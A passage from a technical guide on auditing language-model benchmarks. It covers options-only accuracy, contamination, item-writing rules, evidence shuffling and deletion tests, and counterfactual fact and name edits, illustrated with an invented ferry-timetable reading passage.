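The same group repeated the test on newer models in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025). GPT-5 answered 55.7% of ARC questions from the options alone. The group also read 180 reasoning traces, the text a model writes before it answers. Some traces relied on superficial cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false options or guessed the question. The guessed question matched the original 83% of the time when the model chose the right option, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong one. Balepur and colleagues conclude that options-only success isn't always a flaw, because working out a missing question takes skill.

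Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) draw the opposite conclusion in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, arguing that any options-only accuracy above chance casts doubt on a benchmark because the model hasn't been shown the question. They trained a small model on options alone and tested it the same way on held-out questions. It scored 83% on a revised, two-option version of TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. It scored 39% on MMLU, but 61% on a copy of MMLU that the YourBench tool generated.

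Training can uncover cues that a model wouldn't otherwise use. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the same small model scored 23% when prompted without training and 41% after training. Chandak and colleagues also accept that models don't necessarily rely on such cues when they can see the question. They cite *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, in which Balepur and Rudinger built a set of 820 questions to test this.

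Which side is right depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. If a model works out a missing ARC question and answers it, it has used its knowledge of science, which is what ARC tests. On a reading benchmark, this counts against the item because the model didn't need the text. The fix also depends on how the model found the answer. If it chose the odd one out, the writer should change the options. If it guessed the question and already knew the answer, the question may have to change too.

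Reasoning traces are imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer. A model may also reconstruct a question because it saw the item in training, which Balepur and colleagues could not rule out. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve current models on medical benchmarks, and even the strongest reconstructed only about 25% of hidden questions from their four options. This figure is much lower than 83% partly because it counts every question, not just those where the model guessed a question and got the answer right.

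### BenchMarker's audit of twelve benchmarks

Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, describe a toolkit that uses language models to look for three kinds of flaw:

- **Contamination:** the item appears on a web page, word for word or nearly so.
- **Shortcuts:** three models, by majority vote, choose the right answer from the options alone, but the question they infer doesn't match the real one.
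- **Writing errors:** the item breaks one or more of 19 rules from a rubric developed for nursing exams.

One example question asks what belongs in a recycling bin: used motor oil, a used soda can, used styrofoam plates or leftover medicine. A model has used a shortcut if it picks the can because it is the only drink, instead of inferring that the question is about recycling.

Seven of the 19 rules are especially useful for finding giveaways. The ferry examples are invented.

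| Rule | A violation |
|---|---|
| Every option fits the question's grammar | "The ferry sails to an …", where only "island" fits |
| Wrong options are plausible | "The islanders dislike visitors" in item C |
| The right option doesn't repeat words from the question | "What does a day ticket allow?" answered by "travel all day" |
| Logic alone doesn't reveal the answer | A question asks "who", and only one option is a person |
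| The right option doesn't combine parts of the others | "7:40 from Velm" beside "7:40 from Osker" and "9:10 from Velm" |
| Options are similar in length and detail | "14 crowns, valid until the last boat" |
| Absolute words appear only where they are true | "The ferry never sails in wind" as a wrong option |

The other twelve rules mostly concern clarity and format. The question should be focused, complete, clearly worded and free of unnecessary information, and it should have one best answer. Writers should avoid negative questions, blanks to fill in and vague words such as "often". They should put numbers in order and avoid "all of the above", "none of the above" and combined options such as "A and B". Some rules don't suit every benchmark. A test of long-text reading, for instance, needs text that is irrelevant to the answer.

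Balepur and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with 8,042 human judgements. The last column shows the accuracy of a judge that labels every item as sound.

| Flaw | Best single judge | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa | Accuracy of "no flaw" every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | GPT-5 with Google search | 71% | 0.44 | 46% |
| Shortcuts | GPT-5 | 82% | 0.61 | 64% |
| Writing errors in benchmarks | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 0.53 | 74% |
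| Writing errors in student exams | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 0.33 | 93% |

Two human annotators agreed on 84% of the contamination labels, 84% of the shortcut labels and at least 85% of the labels for each writing rule, so the shortcut judge comes close to human agreement. But the annotators checked only whether the inferred question matched the original, not whether a model had used a cue. On the student exams, where violations are rare, the judge makes more mistakes than it would by approving everything. The same could happen in audits of other well-written benchmarks.

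The toolkit then audited up to 1,000 items from each of twelve benchmarks. The first four come from student exams.

| Benchmark | Right from options alone | Judged a shortcut | Found online | Two or more writing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 22% | 20% | 17% | 44% |
| ARC | 55% | 6% | 39% | 43% |
| MMLU | 49% | 9% | 45% | 64% |
| SAT (maths) | 38% | 21% | 24% | 25% |
| CommonsenseQA | 14% | 4% | 6% | 96% |
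| HellaSwag | 84% | 14% | 0% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA | 51% | 21% | 4% | 90% |
| PIQA | 88% | 20% | 5% | 93% |
| QASC | 13% | 4% | 6% | 97% |
| SocialIQA | 52% | 23% | 0% | 95% |
| SuperGPQA | 27% | 10% | 6% | 77% |
| TruthfulQA | 83% | 6% | 47% | 97% |

The exam items break fewer writing rules but appear online more often, partly because study sites copy them. The shortcut column can overcount or undercount shortcuts. AQuA's questions have five options, so 22% is about what guessing would achieve, and many of its "shortcuts" may be lucky guesses. On TruthfulQA, the models usually inferred the right question, so only 6% of items count as shortcuts. But nearly half of TruthfulQA is online, and a model that remembers an item can also reconstruct its question. An auditor of a reading benchmark should therefore keep the first column as well as the second.

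Writing errors had the clearest effect on scores. Ten models averaged 75% on items with two or more errors and 83% on the rest, and the average was lower on the items with errors in all eleven benchmarks that had both kinds. Removing the items with two or more errors moved some models by up to two places in the ranking, more than removing random items did. Removing contaminated items or shortcuts left the ranking unchanged.

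### When one question gives away another

Another item on the same text can also provide a cue, as when the question about the 7:40 boat gave away the answer to item B. According to Freedle and Kostin, such cues explain part of people's success at guessing SAT answers. Answer options can also give away an answer if the same time or name appears in several items.

If a benchmark puts several questions in one prompt, an auditor can find these leaks by running each item closed-book twice, once alone and once with all the other questions on its text. If accuracy rises with the other questions present, the auditor can add them one at a time to find which one is responsible. For a text with 20 questions, the first pass takes 40 prompts, while testing each question with every other one separately would take 380. The writer can then remove the unnecessary fact, for instance by asking what passengers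 on "the first boat" see when they arrive, without giving either time.

### Harder options and free answers

Adding more and harder wrong options is a popular repair. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of MMLU's four, and a language model wrote the extra ones. GoldenSwag is a revision of HellaSwag that removes faulty items. To compare benchmarks with different numbers of options, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, rescale the options-only accuracy A for k options:

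rescaled score = (k × A − 1) / (k − 1)

The formula gives 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. The table applies it to the results of the model that Chandak and colleagues trained, and adds two of BenchMarker's checks.

| Benchmark | Options-only accuracy | Rescaled | Implausible wrong options | More than one correct option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 39% | 0.19 | 7% | 10% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 0.34 | 17% | 22% |
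| HellaSwag | 87% | 0.83 | – | 18% |
| GoldenSwag | 93% | 0.91 | – | 4% |

Both revisions, MMLU-Pro and GoldenSwag, made it easier for a trained model to recognise the right option. MMLU-Pro is harder than MMLU, with an average score of 63% against 79%, but new faults may explain part of the drop. For example, one question asks how an element's atomic number changes, and the reference answer is "zero", but an option marked wrong is "does not change", which means the same thing. GoldenSwag greatly reduced the number of items with several correct endings, but the share of items with grammatical mismatches rose from 68% to 79%.

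Raman and colleagues prompted 27 models instead of training one, and most of them gained less from MMLU-Pro's options than from MMLU's. Harder options may therefore reduce guessing by ordinary models while leaving patterns that a model can be trained to find. Raman and colleagues also replaced one option with "No other option is correct", which was then the right answer in a quarter of four-option questions. This reduced what models could gain from the options alone, but reasoning models chose the new option 56% of the time, apparently because they treated the questions as possible trick questions.

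Asking a model to rewrite the items doesn't reliably fix them either. Balepur and colleagues gave three models TruthfulQA items to rewrite, along with a list of the rules each item broke. The share of items with two or more errors fell from 97% to 64–68%, but more than half of the rewritten items had a new error.

Removing the answer options removes every cue in them. Chandak and colleagues have the tested model answer in its own words, and a second model checks whether the answer matches the reference. On a set of maths problems, this method agreed almost perfectly with an exact check (0.97 on a statistic similar to kappa), while multiple-choice results agreed poorly (0.26). But many questions need their options to show what kind of answer is expected. Removing questions that were too vague or had several right answers cut the datasets by more than half and left a larger share of science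 and maths questions. Removing the options can also affect comparisons between models. In *From Small to Large*, smaller models trailed larger ones by 10.1 points with options and 13.4 without.

Making item C free-response wouldn't fix it. "Because it's dangerous" is just as easy to guess without options, and it would still match the reference answer.

### Tying the wrong options to the text

Berzak, Malmaud and Levy (2020), in *STARC*, propose a method designed for reading questions. Each question has four options with fixed roles:

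- the correct answer, which depends on a marked part of the text but normally doesn't repeat its wording
- a plausible misunderstanding of that same part
- a wrong answer based on another part of the text
- a wrong answer that sounds plausible but has no support in the text

The writers also keep the options similar in length and avoid patterns that make the correct one stand out. Berzak and colleagues wrote the 486 questions in OneStopQA this way, based on 30 newspaper articles. They used crowdworkers and RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, to compare OneStopQA with RACE, a large set of reading questions from school exams. Random guessing would get 25% of the questions right.

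| Test | RACE | OneStopQA |
|---|---|---|
| People, no passage | about 39% | about 32% |
| RoBERTa, no passage | 47.1% | 37.2% |
| RoBERTa, options only | 40.0% | 34.7% |
| RoBERTa, passage and options but no question | 60.8% | 68.8% |
| Items that three people all judged not to have exactly one correct answer | 18.3% | 3.4% |

OneStopQA is harder to guess than RACE and has far fewer defective items. The option rules may not be the only reason, because the writers also tested each question on 32 people and revised any question that more than 60% guessed correctly before reading the text. RoBERTa had also trained mainly on RACE, which gave it more chance to learn that dataset's patterns. The fourth row shows a drawback of the method. When only the correct option is a true statement about the text, a model can often find it without being given the question.

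People and RoBERTa both guessed correctly on 12% of OneStopQA's questions. This is the overlap expected from their separate scores if their guesses were unrelated (0.32 × 0.37), so a trial with people is a poor way to find the questions that a model can guess. Such a trial also can't prevent a model from recalling answers. For example, one OneStopQA question is about the purpose of the 1961 Convention on Drugs, which a current model can probably recall.

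Applied to item C, the method gives these options:

| Role | Option |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | People on board could fall over |
| Misunderstanding of "throw passengers off their feet" | Passengers could be thrown into the sea |
| Based on the sentence about the new boat | The larger boat is harder to steer |
| Plausible but unsupported | The waves could damage the pier |

The reference answer had to change because "passengers could get hurt" would also cover being thrown into the sea. The wording also matters, since a word-overlap rule might find "passengers could fall over on deck", which shares two important words with the passage.

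The writer still has to repeat the closed-book runs and the solvability check. If models keep choosing the right option much more than a quarter of the time, the question itself is too easy to guess. The writer could then replace it with one that readers can answer only from the passage, such as who decides to cancel a sailing, with the captain, the coastguard, the ferry company and the harbour master as the options.

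## Changing the evidence to see whether the answer changes

A closed-book run removes the whole text, so it can't show how a model answers when the text is there. Suppose the ferry passage also said that a bus meets the first boat on Osker at 8:15. A model without the passage would still get item B, the arrival time, right only about a quarter of the time, and that low score would correctly show that the item depends on the passage. But a model given the passage could copy 8:15 from the sentence about the bus instead of adding the crossing time to the departure time, so the item would no longer test the addition.

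An auditor can change the evidence, leave the question alone and check whether the answer changes. But an edit rarely changes only one thing. *Identity or Evidence?* gave Claude Opus 5 a file of genetic evidence and asked whether a drug programme had advanced beyond Phase II, the middle stage of clinical trials. Deleting the file raised accuracy from 78.3% to 83.6%, but it also shortened the prompt and changed its format, and further tests couldn't establish which of these changes had mattered. An auditor therefore needs a comparison edit that either alters the prompt's length and format in the same way while leaving the evidence intact, or changes the evidence without altering the length and format.

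### Swapping texts between items

One way to keep the format is to give each question a text that belongs to another item. Shao (2026), in *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, turns this into a measurement:

1. Score a model on every question with its own text. This accuracy is Acc_full.
2. Shuffle the texts so that each question comes with another item's text. Keep the questions and reference answers as they are, and score the model again.
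3. Repeat with new shuffles and average the results to get Acc_shuf. Shao used eight shuffles and recommends at least 20.
4. Subtract to get the evidence-shuffling difference:

ΔEvi = Acc_full − Acc_shuf

Shao reports this next to the Metadata Prior Dominance Score, or MPDS:

MPDS = Acc_meta / Acc_full

Acc_meta is the accuracy of a rule that uses only metadata, such as the question type or the expected answer format, and always gives the most common answer for that type.

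A benchmark might have 100 yes/no questions, each about a different notice. Sixty begin with "Is", and the answer to 48 of those is "yes". Forty begin with "Does", and the answer to 28 of those is "no". A rule that answers "yes" to "Is" and "no" to "Does" gets 76 right. If a model scores 95% with the correct notices, MPDS is 0.76 / 0.95 = 0.80, which looks bad. But if the model's accuracy falls to 55% with shuffled notices, ΔEvi is 0.40, so the model was using the notices even though the answers are fairly predictable. If it still scored 95% with shuffled notices, ΔEvi would be zero, but MPDS would still be 0.80.

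MPDS is also hard to interpret alone because it mixes predictability with difficulty. It equals 1 whether the rule and the model both score 50% or both score 80%. To show that a metadata check can miss a complete lack of dependence on the evidence, Shao built an artificial version of HotpotQA with a moderate MPDS of 0.643 and a ΔEvi of exactly zero. None of the real benchmarks in the study had this combination.

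The choice of model can reverse the result. Shao shuffled the premises in SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs. A simple classifier based on word frequencies had a ΔEvi of −0.01, which suggests that the premises don't matter. BERT, a language model from 2018, had a ΔEvi of 0.37, and three related models had values between 0.26 and 0.30. The simple classifier was too weak to relate the two sentences, so changing the premise barely affected its performance. Although the stronger models used the premises, SNLI still has the cues that hypothesis-only baselines exposed, and one of these models labelled 60% of the pairs correctly without the premise.

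On FEVER, which tests whether evidence from Wikipedia supports a claim, ΔEvi was 0.13 for the simple classifier and 0.63–0.68 for the stronger models. When given the wrong evidence, one model abstained on at least 1,980 of the 2,000 items in every shuffle. Abstaining is sensible here, but it means ΔEvi partly measures whether a model detects the mismatch and abstains. As with closed-book runs, the auditor should also require a guess.

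Skewed labels can make the test almost useless. Shao labelled 600 HotpotQA items by a rule of thumb, and 578 got the same label. A model that saw only the questions was right 97.5% of the time, and ΔEvi was at most 0.002 for three stronger models. A randomly chosen replacement text comes from an item with the same label about 93% of the time, so even a perfect reader who took the label from the text alone would lose only about seven points. Shao therefore treats the result as a warning and doesn't conclude that the evidence is irrelevant.

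A better design swaps texts only between items with different reference answers. *SHAPE* (2022), a study of models that combine several kinds of input, separates swaps within a class from swaps between classes for a similar reason. It refines *Perceptual Score* (2021), which drew replacements at random from the whole test set.

Another problem with reading benchmarks is that their texts are usually about different subjects. If the question about the ferry fare comes with a passage about beekeeping, the model can tell that the passage is no help, and the test becomes in effect a closed-book run. A different ferry's timetable would be a more demanding replacement. A model that gives the other ferry's fare is matching phrases without checking which ferry the question is about, so the auditor should save the wrong answers as well as the score.

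### Deleting one piece of evidence at a time

Swapping replaces the whole text, so it can't show whether a question that should take several steps really needs all of them. Tao and colleagues, who built *REALHOP*, test this by deleting the evidence for one step at a time:

1. Ask each question with the full text, and keep the items that the model answers correctly.
2. Delete the evidence for one step and ask again. Restore it, then do the same for every other step.
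3. As a control, delete the same amount of background text and ask again.
4. For each item, work out the share of steps whose deletion makes the answer wrong, and average these shares over the items.

The result is the Behavioral Necessity Rate, or BNR:

BNR = (1/n) × Σ (dᵢ / hᵢ)

Here n is the number of items answered correctly with the full text, hᵢ is the number of steps in item i, and dᵢ is the number of those steps whose deletion makes the answer wrong.

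Suppose a model correctly answers a two-step item and a four-step item. Deleting either step of the two-step item makes its answer wrong, so its share is 2/2 = 1. The answer to the four-step item changes only when the last step is deleted, so its share is 1/4. BNR is (1 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.625. Pooling all six deletions would give 3/6 = 0.5, because the longer item would count twice as much. A BNR of 0.5 could mean either that every item needs half its steps or that half the items need all their steps and the rest need none, so an auditor should also report the share of items that need every step, which is 1/2 here.

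Tao and colleagues ran this test on five benchmarks with three models released in 2026 (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max). The table gives averages across the three models. MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA are standard sets of multi-step questions. The other two benchmarks add false chains of reasoning to make shortcuts harder to use.

| Benchmark | BNR | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, background deleted | Accuracy, one step deleted |
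|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16.6% | 81.2% | 81.5% | 69.7% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0% | 88.6% | 89.1% | 74.5% |
| MuSiQue | 27.4% | 87.4% | 87.3% | 65.4% |
| FalseCoTQA | 43.5% | 63.8% | 59.9% | 36.3% |
| Plausible Distractors | 48.9% | 87.8% | 86.4% | 44.8% |

On the standard benchmarks, models that had answered correctly still did so after about 73–83% of the deletions. They may have already known the answers, found the same fact elsewhere in the text or reached the answer in fewer steps, as with the single-step solutions that researchers have found for many HotpotQA questions. BNR doesn't distinguish between these explanations, though a closed-book run on the same questions would identify many of the answers the models already knew.

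The three standard benchmarks aren't quite comparable. Tao and colleagues deleted a whole paragraph for MuSiQue, but only the marked sentences from one article for HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, where neighbouring sentences could still reveal the deleted fact. This may explain part of the gap between 27.4% and the two lower rates.

The control is necessary because models don't answer consistently. If a model answered every item correctly 90% of the time regardless of the text, a single run with each deletion would produce a BNR of about 10% even though no answer depended on the evidence. Tao and colleagues ran most conditions only once. In a closer comparison on MuSiQue, deleting background text made the models miss 2–3% of the questions they had answered correctly, so inconsistency accounts for little of the 27.4%.

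### Rebuilding questions so that every step matters

Tao and colleagues then rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions. They replaced the people, works and places in each question and its evidence with invented ones, so that a model couldn't recall the answer. They split some facts into two statements that are useful only together. They also added complete chains of facts that lead to a different answer through a similar but incorrect relation. For example, if a question asks where a manuscript by Evan Hale's son is on display, the text also describes a manuscript by Hale's nephew on display in another museum, so a model can't answer by finding the only museum in the text.

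Average BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%. The models still answered 68.5–83.5% of the rebuilt questions correctly with the full text, so the questions remained answerable. BNR rose by about the same amount, 67–70 points, when Tao and colleagues counted only questions that a model had answered correctly in both versions. On the rebuilt questions, deleting background text left 90–93% of correct answers unchanged, compared with about 6% when deleting evidence.

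A smaller experiment with 73 questions separated the effects of the changes. BNR was 23.3% for the original questions and 57.9% after the renaming and rewriting. Adding either of two kinds of competing path raised it to 85–87%, and adding both raised it to 91.3%.

The competing paths probably raise BNR in two ways. They stop a model from guessing by elimination, and they can lead it to a wrong answer once the correct path has a gap. Suppose the ferry passage in Item B also included the fact that the first boat back leaves Osker at 8:05. If the auditor deleted the departure time from Velm, a model might add 35 minutes to 8:05 and answer 8:40. Without the extra sentence, it might have guessed the correct answer, 8:15. The item depends on the deleted fact with or without that sentence, but the size of the effect depends partly on how easily the wrong path misleads the model. Even with the full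 text, about two-thirds of the models' wrong answers to the rebuilt questions were the endpoints of competing paths.

A high BNR can also describe only a small part of a benchmark. On a long-text version with 216 questions, BNR was 96.5–98.1%, but the three models had answered only 27–41% of the questions correctly. For Qwen 3.7 Max, that left about 58 questions to test, so the result doesn't show whether the other 158 need every step.

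Many benchmarks on long documents don't mark which passages contain the evidence. For these, Tao and colleagues deleted a random continuous stretch covering 20% of the text, three times per question. If each answer depended on one short passage, each deletion would remove it about a fifth of the time, and about 51% of correct answers (0.8³) would survive all three. On 100 questions from LongBench v2, 75–82% did, so many of those questions must have been answerable in more than one way. Some wrong answers became right after a deletion, so the drop in accuracy alone would understate how many answers changed. This check is easy to run, but it can't show which passages matter.

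### Facts that appear more than once

A sound question can fail a deletion test because its source text repeats the evidence. If a text gives a ticket price twice, for example, the question can still be answered after either copy is deleted, so neither copy looks necessary. This is the main objection to deletion tests, and it applies to many ordinary documents.

In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search long PDF documents for copies of the facts that questions depend on. In a test sample from MMLongBench-Doc, 19.5% of 154 questions had an exact copy of a needed fact outside the marked evidence. Copies were especially common in financial reports, where 14 of 26 questions had one. Two human reviewers checked a subset and found copies the model had missed. Correcting for these misses would raise the overall rate to 30–33%, though the correction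 is based on only a few questions.

They then covered facts with grey boxes and asked the questions again. Three models received images of the pages, and the fourth received the text. The table shows how many of the correct answers remained correct.

| Model | Fact has copies, marked location covered | Fact has copies, all locations covered | Fact has no copies, marked location covered |
|---|---|---|---|
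| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9% | 30.8% | 20.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8% | 53.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, text only | 76.0% | 20.0% | 11.4% |

For 41–56% of the correct answers to questions whose evidence appeared more than once, covering the marked location made no difference, but covering every copy did. A test that covered only the marked location would have missed that these answers depended on the evidence. The percentages are rough because each model gave only 25 to 32 correct answers to such questions. Yuan and colleagues also chose only pages that contained a copy.

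Benchmark makers who filter questions by single deletions will lose sound ones. Among the questions that Yuan and colleagues examined, DocAttriBench, which finds its evidence by masking parts of a page, had kept 68% of those without copies of the evidence but only 37% of those with copies. Yuan and colleagues had no record of the filtering, so they can't be sure that it caused the difference.

The remedy is to delete every copy of a fact together. For item A, the ferry fare, this means searching the text for "14", "fourteen", "fare" and "ticket", and checking whether each match gives the price of a day ticket. Deleting every match without reading it would remove too much. When Yuan and colleagues covered every block that contained a key number or phrase, they covered three times as much area as when a model checked each match first. Covering every match also changed whether the answer was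 correct for 9.5% of the correctly answered questions without copies, compared with 3.3% for the checked method. The checked method closed 78% of the gap between covering one location and covering all the known ones, but it found only about 55% of the pages with copies. A person should therefore reread the remaining text whenever the answer stays the same after a deletion.

An auditor can also remove evidence in rounds and measure accuracy after each one, as *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) does. If a model still answers correctly after the first round but fails in a later one, several pieces of evidence probably supported the answer. If it still answers correctly after all the relevant evidence is removed, the answer came from memory, a guess or a cue in the question.

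Deleting every copy of a fact can't show which copy a model used. If two sentences both give the fare, the results are the same whichever one the model used. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether removing one passage at a time could show if a model's claims came from the supplied passages. The method scored only 0.54–0.67 across six models, where 0.5 is chance. Where evidence was redundant, a model could produce the same claim from another passage or from memory. *Jevidence* (2026) similarly found that deleting single units located the evidence people had marked only on questions where removing one marked unit changed the model's prediction. An audit of items doesn't need to identify which copy the model used, because it only has to establish that the answer depends on the fact.

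### Comparing no evidence, isolated evidence and the full text

A model may also fail because it can't find the evidence in a long text. Xia separates this from other causes of failure by scoring the same model on the same questions with no evidence, with the marked evidence alone and with the full text. The ratio ONCU, short for Oracle-Reference Normalized Context Utilization, combines the three scores:

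ONCU = (S_full − S_none) / (S_evidence − S_none)

ONCU divides the model's gain from the full text by its gain from the evidence alone. Suppose a model scores 0.30 without evidence, 0.80 with the evidence alone and 0.60 with the full text. The full text adds 0.30 and the evidence alone adds 0.50, so ONCU is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6, which means the model has recovered 60% of the possible gain.

Text informativity subtracts the no-text score from the full-text score, which would give 0.30 here. This difference doesn't show how much of the possible gain the model recovers. A gain of 0.30 is 75% of the possible gain if the evidence alone would add 0.40, but 37.5% if it would add 0.80.

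If the evidence alone doesn't improve on the no-evidence score, the denominator is zero or negative and ONCU is undefined. This happens often enough to affect results. Xia divided 200 HotpotQA questions into 38 groups by type, and isolated evidence didn't help in nine or ten of the groups for each of three models. All of these groups contained comparison questions. The models scored about 0.70–0.78 on those questions without any text, so they would also stand out in a closed-book run.

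A tiny denominator is nearly as bad. With scores of 0.70 without evidence, 0.72 with the evidence alone and 0.75 with the full text, ONCU is 0.05 / 0.02 = 2.5, and one or two different answers could change it a lot. Xia clips the reported values to between 0 and 1 but also publishes the unclipped ones, which are more useful for an audit. A value well above 1, with a reasonably large denominator, suggests that the marked evidence leaves out something in the full text that readers need. A negative value means the model does worse with the full text than with none.

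Xia's results show why a low ratio doesn't necessarily mean the items are bad. On invented long texts, three models recovered 52–58% of the possible gain when given the full text, but 84–99% when given short extracts selected by a search program. On HotpotQA, the full text gave better results than the extracts (72–91% against 54–64%) because the search program often missed a needed passage. Each comparison used the same items, so the difference must come from how the models received the evidence.

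Length also had a large effect. One model, Qwen2.5-14B, recovered nearly all of the gain at 4,000 tokens but 16% at 32,000. At 32,000 tokens, it recovered all of the gain when the evidence was in the last 10% of the text and almost none when it was in the first 80%. Xia tested open models of 8 to 24 billion parameters, and stronger models may do much better. If a model fails an item with the full text but answers it from the marked evidence alone, the auditor has good reason to keep the item.

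### Changing facts and names

Changing a fact gives a more specific prediction than deleting it, because deletion can only make a correct answer disappear, which can happen for many reasons. If the first boat in the ferry passage leaves at 7:50 instead of 7:40, the answer to item B becomes 8:25, and the auditor adds that time to the options. A model that now answers 8:25 has used the departure time, while one that still answers 8:15 has taken the answer from somewhere else.

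*Faithfulness-QA* (2026) automates such changes on a large scale:

1. Collect names, places, dates and numbers from all the texts, sorted by type. The 19,035 texts in this case yielded 76,953 of them.
2. Find the reference answer among the names and numbers in its own text, and drop the item if there is no match.
3. Pick a different entry of the same type and put it in the text in place of the answer.
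4. Make the new entry the reference answer.

The method follows earlier work such as *DisentQA* (2022), which replaced every appearance of the answer in the text. Replacing every appearance matters because a text that gives the fare as 14 crowns in one sentence and 17 in another has no single correct answer. The matching in step 2 keeps item A but drops item B, because 8:15 isn't in the passage. A fully automatic audit would therefore test mostly the items that can be answered by span lookup. For the others, someone has to change the underlying facts and work out the new answer by hand.

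*Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) makes the test stricter by using pairs of texts. The two copies in a pair are identical except for one invented value, and the model is asked the same question about both. A model that uses the text should answer with the value in the copy it was given. It can't recall either value from memory because both are invented, and if it ignores the difference between the copies, it will get at least one answer wrong.

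Changed facts can contradict the rest of the text or a model's training data. If the boat now leaves at 7:50 but a bus still meets it at 8:15, a careful reader will notice the conflict. If the text moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a model may answer from its training data instead. The auditor should state in the prompt that the answer must come from the text, and should count answers that match the original text separately from other errors.

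Replacing all the names avoids most conflicts with outside knowledge, but it takes a lot of care. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) uses the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, with 12 questions for each. The researchers made ten fictitious versions of every article by replacing people, places, dates and numbers. Rules kept each version coherent. For example, events had to stay in order, and if an article reported fourteen casualties, with nine injured and five dead, the new numbers also had to add up. A language model drafted the annotations and questions, but people had to correct almost half of the question-and-answer pairs. The work took about two hours per article.

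All nine models did worse on the fictitious versions. On questions that required reasoning and whose answers had changed, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. Across all questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate model, scoring 95.7% on the original articles and 92.3% on the fictitious ones. Its error rate rose by almost 80%, from 4.3% to 7.7%.

Recall of the original answers doesn't explain most of these errors. When models failed a reasoning question about a fictitious article, they gave the original article's answer only 1.0–3.2% of the time. Familiar names may help a model follow a text even when it isn't recalling the answer. If so, part of the drop comes from the articles being harder to read, and attributing all of it to memorisation would overestimate how much the models had memorised. But on reasoning questions whose answers stayed the same after the replacement,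 only three of the nine models did significantly worse, so unfamiliar names can't have made every question harder.

For the three models in the main comparison, accuracy fell as the share of replaced names and numbers rose towards half, then partly recovered as the share approached 100%. Tighidet and colleagues attribute the dip to conflicts between the changed facts and what the models had learned about the remaining real names. An auditor should therefore replace related names and numbers together, or expect some failures that the item did not cause.

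Replacing names with codes is quicker. *Identity or Evidence?* did this for 96 questions about scientific papers and also removed increasing amounts of the supporting passage.

| Words removed from the passage | Accuracy with names | Accuracy with codes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 33% | 95.8% | 94.8% |
| 66% | 86.5% | 77.1% |
| 100% | 53.1% | 39.6% |

Using gene names instead of codes raised scores by 13.5 points without the full passage, but made no difference with it. Codes remove some meaning along with the gene's identity, so recall may not explain the whole gap. Replacing the name with a description of the gene's function didn't conceal which gene it was. When asked, a model identified the gene from 114 of 120 such descriptions, compared with 2 of 72 prompts that used codes.

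A benchmark maker can avoid replacement by inventing the texts. In *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generate biographies of fictional people and ask about their details. Two models that received only the questions failed, as intended. One task includes versions with the needed detail removed. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly when the detail is present and declines when it is absent. This scoring rule would suit any deletion test, because a model can't score well by always guessing or always declining.

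Invented texts make it harder to measure what a model's stored knowledge adds, because there is no real version for comparison. *SynthWorlds* (2025) creates two parallel collections with matching tasks, one about real people and places and one about invented ones. The difference between a model's scores on the two collections estimates how much its stored knowledge helps.

### Checking the edits and choosing the models

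An edit can fail without the results showing it. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, describe such a failure in their own work on safety benchmarks. One part of their program changed the labels of the answer options, but the part that built the final prompt didn't use the changed labels. On two benchmarks, all of the "edited" prompts were identical to the originals. An earlier check had found almost no problems because it examined prompts from a different part of the program. In an audit of reading items, this bug would make it look as if the answers don't depend on the evidence. Auditors can catch it by saving the exact prompts that the model received, comparing them before and after each edit, and reading a few dozen.

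It also helps to include an edit that should certainly change the model's answers. *Identity or Evidence?* added a line to its prompts that gave the correct answer 95% of the time, and accuracy rose to 96.2%. When the line's content was unrelated to the answer, accuracy was 47.9%, close to chance. The test could therefore detect when the model used evidence, although one explicit hint is much easier to use than facts scattered through a document. For a reading benchmark, the auditor could include a few items like A, whose answers must change when the fare does.

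When resampling items to calculate uncertainty, the auditor should keep the original and edited versions of each item together. Li and colleagues point out that resampling them separately ignores the pairing and makes the intervals too wide, which can hide a real effect.

These results all depend on the model tested. On FalseCoTQA, BNR was 39.3% for Qwen 3.7 Max and 46.4% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, on the same questions with the same deletions. A newer model may have learned the missing fact, or may infer the answer from the remaining text in a way the others missed. If one model repeatedly answers correctly without the evidence, there is some other way to get the answer, and a person can look for it in the remaining text. If every model fails, a different model might still succeed, so the auditor should repeat the deletions on a sample of items whenever a clearly stronger model is tested on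 the benchmark.

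## Telling span lookup from reasoning

Deleting the fare from the ferry passage makes a model miss item A, and deleting the crossing time makes it miss item B. Both items depend on their evidence, but item A only requires finding the right sentence, while item B also requires addition. Benchmark makers often claim that their questions "require reasoning", which is too vague to test. An auditor can test claims about how much evidence the answer needs, how scattered it is, how many steps build on earlier ones, and how far the question's wording differs from the text's.

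### Scope, dispersion and depth

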